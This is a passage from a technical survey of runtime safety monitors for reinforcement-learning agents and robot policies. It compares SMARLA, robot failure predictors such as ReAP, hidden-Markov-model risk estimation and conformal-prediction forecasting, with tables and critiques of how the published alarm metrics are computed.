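| | Lower bound | 44 | 51 | 19 | 1 of 868 |
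| Highway | Upper bound | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1 | 46 of 941 |
| | Plain estimate | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1 | 40 of 941 |
| | Lower bound | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1 | 38 of 941 |

The Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car results are very good. Even the shortest lead time under the upper-bound rule is 57 steps, and false alarms are rare. The researchers recommend this rule because it gains time with little downside, and the results on these two problems support that. The risk estimate also changes in sensible ways. In one unsafe Cart-Pole run, it rose while the pole leaned right and the cart moved right to get back under it. In a safe run, the agent made the same correction over a much shorter distance and the estimate fell.

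The monitor does much worse on the highway, the most realistic of the three problems, where the average lead time is 3 steps and the shortest is 1. In one of the published examples, the car moves into the right-hand lane and speeds up behind a slower vehicle. The predicted risk begins to rise at step 12 and passes 50% at step 14, when the car is already closing in at high speed.

The paper gives a more favourable figure for the highway, with 48% of the run remaining at step 15 on average. That is about right for a run of 29 steps, the average over all runs, but runs that end in a collision are much shorter. The average alarm time and lead time in the table add up to a collision at about step 7, so most of the collisions that the monitor caught had already happened by step 15.

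In the highway rows, the average alarm comes earlier under the lower-bound rule than under the upper-bound rule, even though the lower bound can't reach 50% before the upper bound in any single run. This is probably because each average covers only the violations that rule caught, and the lower-bound rule missed some that the others caught late. A rule can therefore improve its average alarm time by missing the hard cases.

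### What the confidence interval measures

The interval comes from the disagreement among the trees. If p is the average of their estimates, σ is the standard deviation and m is the number of trees, the interval is

p ± 1.96 · σ / √m

The formula for the upper bound estimates how much the forest's average would change if someone grew another forest of the same size from the same runs. It does not support Zolfagharian and colleagues' interpretation that the actual probability of a violation has a 97.5% chance of staying below the bound. Adding trees narrows the interval without adding information about the agent. If the training runs lack some type of failure, all the trees will miss it, and the interval around the wrong answer will be narrow.

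Whether the monitor raises an alarm therefore depends on the number of trees in the forest. Suppose each tree outputs yes or no, as fully grown trees usually do, and 45% of them predict a violation. The standard deviation is √(0.45 × 0.55), or about 0.50. With 100 trees, the upper bound is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 and the monitor raises an alarm. With 1,000 trees, the upper bound is 0.45 + 0.03 = 0.48 and it doesn't.

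When each tree outputs only yes or no, the three rules are equivalent to three thresholds on the plain estimate. With 100 trees, the upper bound reaches 50% when about 40% of the trees predict a violation, and the lower bound reaches it at about 60%. With 1,000 trees, the figures are 47% and 53%. An engineer who wants earlier alarms can set the threshold to 40% directly, and adding trees later won't change it.

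To reproduce the published rule, a programmer needs to know the number of trees in the forest and the formula for the bounds. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, describes the forest as having "standard hyperparameter values", which in scikit-learn, a widely used library, means 100 trees. The paper and the thesis both print the bounds once with the factor 1.96 and once without it. In the example with 100 trees, omitting the factor gives an upper bound just under 0.50, so the alarm depends on which formula the programmer uses.

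### How many alarms are right

A risk estimate can rise above the alarm threshold, such as 50%, and then fall again. An alarm that only displays a warning can turn off when the estimate falls, but one that hands control to a backup controller ends the agent's run, and a later drop in the estimate doesn't change that. This second kind of alarm is latched, meaning it stays on once triggered, so a safe run counts as a false alarm if the estimate crosses the threshold at any step.

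On the highway, the monitor using the upper-bound rule caught 40 collisions and raised an alarm in 46 safe runs. If an alarm stays on once raised, 40 of the 86 alarms are correct, a precision of 47%. Yet the paper reports precision and recall of 97% on the same runs.

Unlike this figure, the higher ones are weighted averages over safe and unsafe runs, 94% of which are safe. They are also based on the monitor's verdict at a single step, so a false alarm that has ended by then doesn't count. The published scores show the size of this effect. Weighted recall equals the share of runs that the monitor classifies correctly, so 97% at step 15 means about 30 errors in 1,000 runs. If 19 of these are missed collisions, only about 11 safe runs have an alarm at that step. These counts give a macro F1 of 86%, close to the reported 85%.

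| Highway, 1,000 runs | Verdict at step 15 | Latched alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions caught | 40 of 59 | 40 of 59 |
| Safe runs with an alarm | about 11 | 46 |
| Precision | 78% | 47% |
| F1 for unsafe runs | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

About three quarters of the 46 false alarms had disappeared by step 15, but if a backup controller had been attached, all 46 would have interrupted a safe drive.

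The estimate of 47% assumes that both counts come from the same decision rule, which is not certain. The paper attributes the 40 caught collisions to the upper-bound rule, but the scores next to that count match the ones it later gives for the plain rule. In Cart-Pole, for example, it says that F1 reached 95% at step 59, which is the plain rule's figure, while the upper-bound rule reached 95% at step 50. If the 40 caught collisions belong to the plain rule, which raised 40 false alarms, 50% of the alarms would be right. The count of caught collisions may also cover only the runs that still had an alarm at the end. If all 59 collisions had triggered an alarm at some point, the share of correct alarms would be 56% under the upper-bound rule and 60% under the plain one. Between 47% and 60% of the highway alarms were therefore right, compared with about 90% for Cart-Pole and 99% for Mountain-Car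 under the upper-bound rule.

These shares would be lower for safer agents. If the highway agent crashed a tenth as often and the monitor had the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 8% of the alarms would be correct.

### Counting visits

Zolfagharian and colleagues suspected that the highway monitor had too little information, so they replaced the zeros and ones with the number of visits to each abstract state. Macro F1 at step 20 rose to 92%. By the same arithmetic as before, the monitor caught about 50 of the 59 collisions.

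The number of safe runs with an alarm also rose, from 46 to 67 under the upper-bound rule and from 40 to 51 under the plain rule. The share of latched alarms that were correct therefore hardly changed, or fell slightly. Recall improved, but the per-step score overstates the practical benefit of the change.

Visit counts caused another problem when d was 0.9 or more. The risk estimate started above 50% in every run and fell during safe runs, so the monitor would have raised an alarm at once. This probably happened because collisions cut runs short, which made low visit counts a sign of collision, and every run has low counts at the start. The researchers therefore accepted only values of d that kept the initial risk below the threshold.

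### Choosing the bucket size and the threshold

If d is too large, safe and dangerous states end up in the same abstract state. If it is too small, most abstract states appear in only a few training runs, and the forest can't learn whether they predict a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues choose d in two stages. They first train forests on 70% of the runs, using values of d that produce from a few hundred to about 100,000 abstract states, and keep the values that best classify the other 30%. These scores are based on complete runs, in which any violation has already happened, so they then replay runs step by step and pick the value that gives accurate predictions earliest.

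The best range depends on the reward, which sets the scale of the Q-values. It was 0.1 to 0.3 for Cart-Pole, 0.06 to 0.6 for the highway and 0.5 to 1,000 for Mountain-Car.

The Mountain-Car range is surprising because, at d = 1,000, accurate Q-values would put every state into one group. The agent loses 1 point per step for at most 200 steps, and another 200 for crossing the border, so an accurate Q-value can't be much below −400 and would round up to zero. Since the forest still worked well, the network's Q-values must have spread far beyond any reward the agent could receive. SMARLA can apparently use Q-values that predict reward badly, as long as their errors are consistent from run to run.

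The researchers also tried risk thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. The 25% threshold gave earlier alarms but more false ones, while the 75% threshold gave later alarms and missed more violations, so they chose 50%. They compared the thresholds on the same 1,000 runs they used for the final results, which makes the published scores slightly optimistic. They advise engineers to repeat the comparison on runs from their own system. Those runs should be separate from those used for the final test.

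### Limits of the method

SMARLA needs a separate Q-value for every action, so it works only with agents that choose from a short list of actions. Zolfagharian and colleagues say that engineers can divide continuous actions into discrete ones. This works for a steering angle, but a robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint would have ten million actions.

The method also assumes a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The researchers consider this realistic because safety-critical systems should avoid random actions. They built the monitor for Q-learning because it is common and well studied, but this choice excludes policies that output an action directly.

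During operation, an agent can enter abstract states that never occurred in the training runs. Zolfagharian lists two responses: stopping the agent, or ignoring the new state and relying on the others. The experiments used the second, because new abstract states were few and the monitor still classified those runs correctly. However, the test runs came from the same simulator as the training runs. If conditions change, many states may be new, and a monitor that ignores them will base its estimate on the few that occurred in training. An operator who ignores new states should at least count them, since a rising count is itself a warning.

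The approach assumes that the Q-value patterns that preceded violations in testing will also precede them in operation. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor can't learn from failures that nobody has observed. It also needs many observed failures. The training sets contained between 215 and 279 unsafe runs, and an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs would need more than two million runs to produce as many. The researchers suggest taking extra failures from the later stages of the agent's training. A search tool such as STARLA, from the same group, can also find some failures faster than random runs do.

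Zolfagharian and colleagues did not compare their monitor with any other. They excluded methods that need the network's internals, images or a model of the environment, and they did not test monitors that learn a Markov model from recorded runs. They argue that Q-values are more compact than the state, but the state in Cart-Pole is four numbers, compared with a row of 1,659 digits. A small classifier that reads the cart's position and speed would have been a simpler comparison, and it might do just as well. Without that test, it isn't clear how much the Q-values contribute.

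### Q-values that measure safety

The mismatch between reward and safety goes away if the Q-value measures safety in the first place. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) trains such a function for robot policies learned from demonstrations. Where an ordinary Q-value adds up future rewards, this one takes the smallest future safety margin:

Q(s, a) = average over runs of [ min over k ≥ 0 of γᵏ · R(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) ]

R is the safety margin at one step, and k counts the steps from now. A negative value is an early warning that the policy is probably heading for a failure. No forest is necessary, because the value is already defined in terms of the event the engineer wants to avoid.

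The average in this formula can hide a substantial risk. Suppose nine out of ten runs from a state have a smallest margin of 0.5 and the tenth fails with a margin of −0.2. Ignoring the discount, the average is 0.43, so the state looks safe despite a 10% chance of failure. To control that chance, an engineer has to estimate it directly or raise the alarm threshold well above zero.

### Failure prediction for large robot policies

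The largest recent tests of learned failure predictors use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models and similar networks. Most of these policies learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, and the predictors are trained to predict task failure rather than violations of a safety property. The method is otherwise the same as SMARLA's, in which a classifier trained on labelled runs raises an alarm when its output crosses a threshold.

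Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared several monitors on the same recorded runs. They differ in what they read:

- SAFE trains a small network on labelled runs to recognise failure from the policy's internal signals. One version (MLP) is a plain network and the other (LSTM) has a memory of earlier steps.
- STAC samples several possible actions and checks whether they are consistent with the ones the policy planned a moment earlier.
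- RND measures how unfamiliar the situation is compared with successful runs, and it needs no failed runs.
- FIPER combines unfamiliar observations with the spread among sampled actions.
- ReAP, the researchers' own monitor, reads camera images and the actions that the policy proposes.

ReAP has two parts. A detector learns to estimate the risk of failure from the current images. A predictor estimates what the detector's internal summary of the scene will be after the robot carries out the proposed actions, and the detector estimates the risk from that summary too. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk is too high. The actions affect the predictor's performance, since its score fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different run of the same task.

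That score is balanced time-weighted accuracy:

½ · (average share of the run left after the alarm, over all failed runs + share of successful runs with no alarm)

A missed failure counts as zero in the first term. The formula treats alarms as latched, so a brief false alarm counts in full. A monitor scores 0.5 if it always raises an alarm at the first step or if it never raises one.

The table shows how many failures each monitor caught and how many successful runs it interrupted, calculated from the published scores. It covers two policies on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. The test included 150 runs of each policy. OpenVLA failed in 75 of its runs and π₀ in 60.

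| Monitor | OpenVLA: caught | OpenVLA: false alarms | OpenVLA: score | π₀: caught | π₀: false alarms | π₀: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | – | – | – | 94% | 79% | 0.490 |
| RND | 67% | 24% | 0.584 | 84% | 9% | 0.751 |
| FIPER | 68% | 7% | 0.559 | 85% | 12% | 0.683 |
| SAFE (MLP) | 49% | 12% | 0.622 | 84% | 11% | 0.758 |
| SAFE (LSTM) | 16% | 11% | 0.502 | 90% | 16% | 0.724 |
| ReAP | 81% | 27% | 0.701 | 78% | 5% | 0.780 |

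STAC doesn't work with OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time and so has no earlier plan to compare against. On π₀ it caught nearly every failure, but it also raised an alarm in most successful runs and scored slightly below a monitor that does nothing.

ReAP had the highest score for both policies, and for two others on a second set of simulated tasks. On π₀ it caught the fewest failures and had the fewest false alarms. On OpenVLA it caught the most failures but interrupted over a quarter of the successful runs. FIPER caught fewer failures there but had only about a quarter as many false alarms, so whether ReAP is the best choice for OpenVLA depends on how serious an unnecessary stop is.

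FIPER's alarms came late, though. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model mark roughly when each failure began. On OpenVLA, FIPER's alarms came after that point by an average of about half the run's length, while ReAP's came before it by an average of 8% of the run's length. ReAP also interrupted 27% of successful runs, so some of its early alarms in failing runs may have been unrelated to the failure. Diff-DAgger, another monitor in the comparison, gave an even longer average warning on π₀ but raised false alarms in 93% of successful runs.

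How engineers label the runs can matter as much as which monitor they choose. SAFE originally labeled every moment of a failed run as a failure. For both ReAP and SAFE, Liu and colleagues instead used a label that rises steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at its end. On OpenVLA, this change raised the score of SAFE (MLP) from 0.498 to 0.622 because its alarms came much earlier, but the share of failures it caught fell from about 67% to 49%. The table therefore shows a version of SAFE adjusted to suit a score that rewards early alarms.

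Setting the detector's threshold separately for each moment of the run caused false alarms in about 70% of OpenVLA's successful runs, because every moment was another chance to cross the threshold. Setting the thresholds for the run as a whole reduced this to 21%. The best version also adjusts the threshold to the fraction of the run completed, but a run's total length isn't known in advance, so a live monitor would have to estimate it. With thresholds based on elapsed time instead, the detector's score fell from 0.671 to 0.535.

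The monitors differ more clearly in running time than in accuracy. On one data-centre graphics processor, the policy π₀.₅ alone took 67 milliseconds to produce its next actions. SAFE added almost nothing, since it reads signals that the policy has already computed. ReAP's predictor added 14 milliseconds, and its detector took 10 and didn't have to wait for the policy. STAC and FIPER took about 224 milliseconds including the policy, because they sample 32 sets of actions each time, and Diff-DAgger took 776. SAFE needs access to the policy's internals, which a vendor may not give, while ReAP needs only the images and the proposed actions.

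Liu and colleagues also tested the monitors on a real two-armed robot, with 40 test runs for each of three tasks. ReAP scored highest on stacking plates (0.818) and picking up cubes (0.718), while SAFE scored highest on folding cloth (0.624, compared with 0.603 for ReAP). With so few runs, the small differences mean little. As in the SMARLA tests, the alarms didn't stop the run.

All the monitors did poorly on new tasks. The researchers trained them on seven of the ten LIBERO tasks and tested them on the other three, using successful runs of the new tasks to set the thresholds. ReAP scored 0.568, the LSTM version of SAFE 0.556 and RND 0.552, all close to the 0.5 of a monitor that never raises an alarm. ReAP did better with a new policy on familiar tasks. Trained on OpenVLA's runs, it scored 0.746 on π₀, compared with 0.780 when trained on π₀'s own runs. These predictors seem to learn mostly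 task-specific patterns, so operators will probably need to record and label new runs before relying on the alarms for a new task.

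## Estimating risk from a model of the system

SMARLA and the robot failure predictors learn which patterns tend to come before a failure, but they don't model how one state leads to the next. An engineer who has such a model can calculate the risk of a violation directly. The model covers the trained agent and its environment together, so its state transitions include the effects of the policy's choices. The calculation also works when the sensors reveal only part of the state, as they usually do outside a simulator.

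### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is a tuple (S, ι, P, Z, O). S is a finite set of states, ι(s) is the probability that a run starts in state s, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. Z is a set of possible observations, and O(s)(z) is the probability that state s produces observation z. The monitor receives the observations but not the states.

Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, use a toy example of a car that is on a dry stretch of road, on ice, or off the road. Its sensor reports "dry" on the dry stretch and "icy" in both other states. The car moves between states with these probabilities:

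| From | To dry | To ice | To off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Off the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The risk rₕ(s) is the probability that a run now in state s violates the safety property within the next h steps. If the property is "never leave the road" and h is 1, the risk is 0.1 on the dry stretch, 0.25 on ice and 1 off the road. Since the monitor doesn't know the state, it averages the risk over all the states the system could be in:

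M(z₀ … zₜ) = Σ P(s | z₀ … zₜ) · rₕ(s)

This estimate has the lowest mean squared error of any based on the same observations. It can still be far off for a single run, because after two "icy" readings the car is either on the road or not.

### Forward filtering

Forward filtering updates the probability of each state after every observation. Suppose the car starts on the dry stretch and the sensor then reports "icy" twice. After the first report, the car is on ice with probability 0.9 and off the road with probability 0.1. The next move gives:

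- on ice: 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225
- off the road: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325
- back on a dry stretch: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

The second "icy" report rules out the dry stretch. Dividing the values for the other two states by their sum, 0.55, gives probabilities of 0.41 for ice and 0.59 for off the road. The risk within one more step is 0.41 × 0.25 + 0.59, or 0.69. Each update takes one pass through the transitions, however long the run has lasted.

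Filtering becomes harder when some events have no known probability. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a plane that is about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The camera's error rates are known, but the probability that the vehicle will wait is not. They model this as a Markov decision process in which the "actions" are unknown choices like the vehicle's, rather than the agent's decisions. The monitor reports the highest risk that any combination of these choices could produce.

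The filter now needs a separate set of state probabilities for every way the vehicle could have behaved. In the example, the camera places the vehicle on the right, then in the middle, then on the left. The probability that the vehicle is really still in the middle is 0.01% under one pattern of behaviour and 2.9% under another.

Each of these sets is a point in a geometric space, and the highest risk always occurs at a corner of the region they cover, so the filter can discard the sets that are not at corners. But Junges and colleagues constructed a model with 2n + 1 states that has 2ⁿ corners, so 41 states can produce over a million. They also proved that dropping any corner can make the monitor underestimate the risk later. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe, because a later observation may be possible only from a state whose probability was rounded to zero.

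### Model checking

The second algorithm of Junges and colleagues turns the whole record into one reachability problem:

1. Make one copy of the model for each observation so far, with every transition leading from one copy to the next.
2. From each state s in the last copy, add a transition to "danger" with probability r(s) and one to "safe" with the remaining probability.
3. Send any path that disagrees with the recorded observations back to the start.
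4. Calculate the highest possible probability of reaching "danger".

If only being off the road now counts as danger in the car example, a path reaches "danger" with probability 0.325 and returns to the start with probability 0.45. The probability p of eventually reaching "danger" therefore satisfies p = 0.325 + 0.45p, which gives p = 0.59, the same as filtering. When there are unknown choices, linear programming finds the worst combination without listing every combination, in time polynomial in the size of the model and the record. But the problem grows with every observation, and the monitor has to solve it again each time.

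Junges and colleagues simulated 50 runs of each of eight models and allowed one second per update. The table shows in how many runs each method reached 500 observations. The exact solver avoids rounding errors. The iterative solver is usually faster but performs poorly when the observations are very unlikely.

| Model | States | Filtering | Model checking, exact | Model checking, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
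| Airport A | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport B, smaller | 20,232 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport B, larger | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Refuelling A | 45,073 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuelling B | 90,145 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Two robots, hidden intention | 377,101 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Two robots, limited view, smaller | 1,001 | 25 | 50 | 47 |
| Two robots, limited view, larger | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

The number of states in a model is a poor guide to how much computation filtering needs. Filtering completed every run of the largest model, where the monitor observes everything except the other robot's intended direction, but only one run of a model with 2,161 states, where the other robot can disappear from view and could then be in many places. The number of states that typically fit the same observations is therefore a better guide.

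The simulated observations came from the same models that the monitors used. The tests measured speed and could not show how accurate the estimates would be on a real system.

### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

In practice, the probabilities must be estimated from data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) learns them from recorded runs and gives each transition an interval instead of a single number. The resulting interval hidden Markov model represents every ordinary model whose probabilities fit the intervals. The monitor reports the highest risk that any of these models gives, so if the true model is among them, the estimate is never lower than the true model's. The paper calls such a monitor cautious.

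Their example has three states. State s₀ always produces the observation "blue", and s₁ and s₂ always produce "orange". From s₀ the system moves to s₁ with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or to s₂ with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The property is that the system never enters s₂, and the horizon is one step, so the risk is 0 in s₁, 1 in s₂ and at most 0.3 in s₀.

Suppose the monitor reads "blue" and then "orange". The system started in s₀ and is now in s₁ or s₂, and the colour doesn't distinguish them. The probability of s₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the monitor reports 0.3. With an alarm threshold of 0.25 it would raise an alarm, even though the true risk might be only 0.1.

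More observations can widen the gap. From s₁, the system stays there or returns to s₀, each with probability 0.5. If the system can't leave s₂, a second "orange" reading rules out only the half of the paths through s₁ that returned to s₀. The probability of s₂ is then between 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45) = 0.18 and 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.46.

For larger models, the monitor treats the position within each interval as an unknown choice and applies the model-checking algorithm above. It can therefore decide in polynomial time whether the risk exceeds a threshold.

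### Learning the intervals

The learning rule adapts a method from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022). Each interval starts out wide, for example from 0.01 to 0.99, and carries a weight n that says how much earlier evidence it represents. If the new runs visit a state N times and the system moves on to a particular next state k times, each end of that transition's interval becomes

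new bound = (n · old bound + k) / (n + N)

With n = 10, N = 100 and k = 20, the interval shrinks to between 0.18 and 0.27, and n rises to 110. The method stores both a low and a high value of n, and uses the low one when new data contradict the current intervals, which gives those data more influence.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge on the true probabilities as the number of runs goes to infinity. With finitely many runs, an interval can miss the true probability, because its width shrinks as 1/N while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N. After 10,000 visits in this example, the interval would be about 0.001 wide, but the observed frequency would typically be off by 0.004. The proof that the monitor is cautious doesn't cover such cases. An error of this size will often be harmless, but the intervals are not confidence intervals.

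Rarely visited states keep wide intervals, which lead to high risk estimates and false alarms. Skurka and colleagues reduce this problem with a loop they call conformance testing. They sample new observation sequences and calculate the lowest and highest risk for each. If the average gap between the two is small enough, they stop learning. Otherwise, they work out which hidden states could have produced the sequences with wide gaps and start new simulated runs from those states. In one two-robot problem, the loop produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. In an airport problem, it made little difference.

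### Accuracy and running time

Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on six models with 101 to 21,520 states. They compared the monitors with an ordinary hidden Markov model learned from the same kind of data, a linear regression, and a neural network combined with conformal prediction. Because they knew the true models, they could also calculate the ideal estimate for each test sequence.

On the small and medium-sized models, the interval monitors had lower miss rates than the ideal monitor at every threshold, with one exception described below, because they overestimated the risk. Their false-alarm rates were still fairly close to the ideal monitor's. The regression and the neural network were much less accurate. The paper presents these error rates as graphs, so exact figures are not available.

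The ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences in one two-robot problem, usually by a small amount. Its errors were much larger in a model designed to include dangerous sections that runs seldom reach. With few samples from those sections, it gave some high-risk sequences low risk estimates. The interval model gave higher estimates because the data was scarce, which is the best argument for using intervals.

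The extra caution takes time. These figures are for a model with 2,161 states and records of 12 observations:

| Monitor | Time to learn | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interval model, with conformance testing | 110 s | 20 ms |
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Linear regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 345 s, on a graphics processor | 1.6 ms |

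None of the methods learned a useful monitor for an airport model with 10,760 states. Learning the full model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were too rare. Junges and colleagues monitored airport models of about that size without difficulty when they already had the probabilities, so the difficulty seems to lie in learning the model rather than using it.

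### Doing the calculation in advance

Van der Maas and Junges do these calculations beforehand, so the monitor can avoid them during operation. They compile a known hidden Markov model into a finite automaton, like the ones that monitor temporal-logic formulas. For the icy road, they count being off the road as the danger and set the alarm threshold at a risk of 0.25. The automaton then raises an alarm after two consecutive "icy" readings, because one "icy" reading after a dry stretch means a risk of 0.1 and two mean 0.59.

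The L* learning algorithm builds the automaton using two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular observation sequence should raise an alarm, which filtering can answer. The second is whether the current automaton is correct for every sequence up to a maximum length. A search tool answers this by either finding a sequence that the automaton gets wrong or proving that there is none. If the tool finds an error, L* uses the first one to revise the automaton.

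The second question is coNP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in every case. The tool still verified monitors over as many as 10²² sequences. When van der Maas and Junges replaced the proof with up to 100,000 random tests, the resulting monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 problems. Junges, Seshia and Torfah also learn monitors by asking questions in *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*. They extend the approach to models with unknown choices, but rely on tests instead of a proof.

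The main limitation is sequence length. For the three-state road, one check took less than a second for sequences of up to 10 observations and about 21 minutes for up to 25. A Cart-Pole episode is much longer, at 200 steps. Also, a monitor counts as correct if it raises no alarm while the risk is below its threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a correct monitor raises no alarm after one "icy" reading, even though a tenth of the cars are already off the road.

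### Building a model from a controller's runs

The models so far describe small, artificial environments. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) builds models of simulated industrial systems: a car's adaptive cruise control, an engine's fuel control and a chemical reactor. The systems have neural-network controllers, some trained by reinforcement learning.

For each controller, Xie and colleagues recorded 20,000 simulated runs. They compressed each state to three numbers and divided the range of each number into ten intervals, which gives up to 1,000 cells. Each cell is an abstract state, and they split any cell whose robustness values vary too much. A cell counts as dangerous if any recorded state in it has a robustness value below a set limit. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often runs moved from one cell to another.

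The monitor reads the full state and looks up its cell, so the model has no hidden states. The model is approximate because it treats all states in a cell alike. Two cars at the same distance from the vehicle ahead may be closing in at different speeds, but if they share a cell, the model predicts the same future for both.

Every five seconds, the monitor calculates the probability of reaching a dangerous cell within ten steps. If the probability exceeds 80%, a conventional backup controller takes over. If a step lasts less than half a second, the forecast ends before the next check, and the monitor can miss a danger that develops in between.

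The table shows the percentage of time steps that met the safety condition and the percentage that met a separate performance target, averaged over 100 runs. SAC, TD3 and DDPG are reinforcement learning algorithms, and the other two controllers learned by imitating a conventional one.

| Controller | Safe: alone | Safe: with monitor | Safe: backup only | On target: alone | On target: with monitor | On target: backup only |
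|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, SAC | 93.0 | 95.6 | 97.4 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 64.8 |
| Cruise control, TD3 | 85.4 | 92.4 | 97.4 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 64.8 |
| Cruise control, imitation | 51.1 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 91.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Fuel control, imitation | 84.5 | 75.9 | 71.8 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 61.4 |
| Reactor, DDPG | 83.6 | 100 | – | 69.9 | 100 | – |

The TD3 result is the most encouraging. The monitor made the car safer without the performance loss of using the backup all the time, so the switching must have been selective. For the imitation controller, safety nearly doubled, but safety and performance were both almost the same as for the backup alone. The backup was probably in control for most of the run, and a monitor that raised an alarm at the first step would have done about as well.

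In the fuel system, the backup was less safe than the neural network, so switching to it reduced safety. Xie and colleagues did not count missed violations or false alarms, so it is hard to judge the monitor separately from the backup.

The cells' "safe" or "dangerous" labels matched the actual state in 83% to 91% of cases for cruise control and in more than 99% for the other systems. The model therefore usually detects danger once it is present, but these figures do not measure the accuracy of the ten-step forecast.

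### The dispute over models

Zolfagharian and colleagues object that a black-box monitor has no model of the environment. Skurka and colleagues reply that engineers can learn a model from runs, and that monitors without one need more data and tend to be less accurate. Much of the disagreement depends on what the engineer has to start with.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| SMARLA | Labelled runs and a Q-value for every action |
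| Junges and colleagues | A complete model, including all known probabilities |
| Van der Maas and Junges | A complete hidden Markov model and a short maximum record |
| Skurka and colleagues | A list of all states and possible transitions, and runs that record the hidden states |
| Xie and colleagues | Readings of the full state and thousands of simulated runs |

Skurka and colleagues gave the competing methods as many samples as their own, but only their own method was given the states and possible transitions in advance and trained on the hidden states as well as the observations. Conformance testing also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. A telecom operator with a vendor's sealed policy might have such a simulator, but someone monitoring a warehouse robot probably wouldn't.

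The competing methods were also fairly weak. A linear regression can't represent complicated patterns, and the neural method was designed for systems without random behaviour. The comparison did not include a random forest like SMARLA's or a network with a memory of earlier steps. The SMARLA tests left out learned Markov models, so neither side has compared its monitor with the other side's best method.

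The test problems also favoured models because each was a hidden Markov model with exactly the states on the learner's list. Skurka and colleagues partly addressed this by hiding some variables from the learner. In a version of the game Snakes and Ladders, the interval monitor then underestimated some risks and had a higher miss rate than the ideal monitor at some thresholds. This is the exception mentioned above. The regression still missed far more than the interval monitor did.

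The evidence favours learning a model when the system has a few thousand states that an engineer can list. It is of little use for judging a robot arm that works from camera images, because nobody could list its states. Cart-Pole would be a good system for comparing the two approaches, since its four-number state is easy to divide into cells and SMARLA's results are already available.

A model can also become wrong after deployment, as parts wear. *Alignment monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second monitor to detect this. At each step, the monitor uses the model to predict the next state, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates an interval for how well the model matches the real system. In tests on a standard set of probabilistic models, it detected mismatches early and used little memory. However, it needs to observe the state, so it doesn't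 directly solve the problem for systems with hidden states.

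## Forecasting violations with statistical guarantees

Engineers can forecast how a run will continue even if they can't list the system's states. A neural network trained on recorded runs predicts the rest of a run from the trajectory so far, and the monitor calculates the robustness value of the extended trajectory. The forecast doesn't show how wrong it might be, so conformal prediction estimates this from the network's errors on runs that were not used to train it.

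### Subtracting an error bound

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, set out the method:

1. Split the recorded runs into a training set and a calibration set, and train the predictor on the training set.
2. Cut each calibration run off at time t, predict the rest, and calculate the predicted robustness value. Subtract the run's actual robustness value. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.
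3. Sort the errors and choose one of them as the bound C.
4. In operation, subtract C from the predicted robustness value of the current run. Raise an alarm unless the result is positive.

The choice in step 3 depends on a simple argument about ranks. Suppose there are n calibration runs, and the current run comes from the same conditions. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the errors are sorted together. The probability that it is among the p smallest is p / (n + 1). To make this at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted error rate, the engineer takes

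p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and uses the p-th smallest calibration error as C. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the errors or the quality of the predictor.

With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, p is 100 × 0.95, so C is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 and the predicted robustness value is 0.6, the lower bound is 0.2 and the monitor raises no alarm. If the prediction were 0.3, the lower bound would be −0.1 and the monitor would raise an alarm, even though the predicted value is positive, which indicates a safe run. An alarm means only that the monitor can't rule out a violation at the chosen confidence. The method puts no limit on the false-alarm rate.

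If p is greater than n, no such error exists and the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires at least 1/δ − 1 calibration runs, which is 19 for δ = 0.05 and 999 for δ = 0.001.

The statistical bound is unnecessary when an exact model of the dynamics is available. Han, Li and Yin (2025) prove in *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* that their monitor raises an alarm exactly when no sequence of controls can still satisfy the formula.

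### What the guarantee covers

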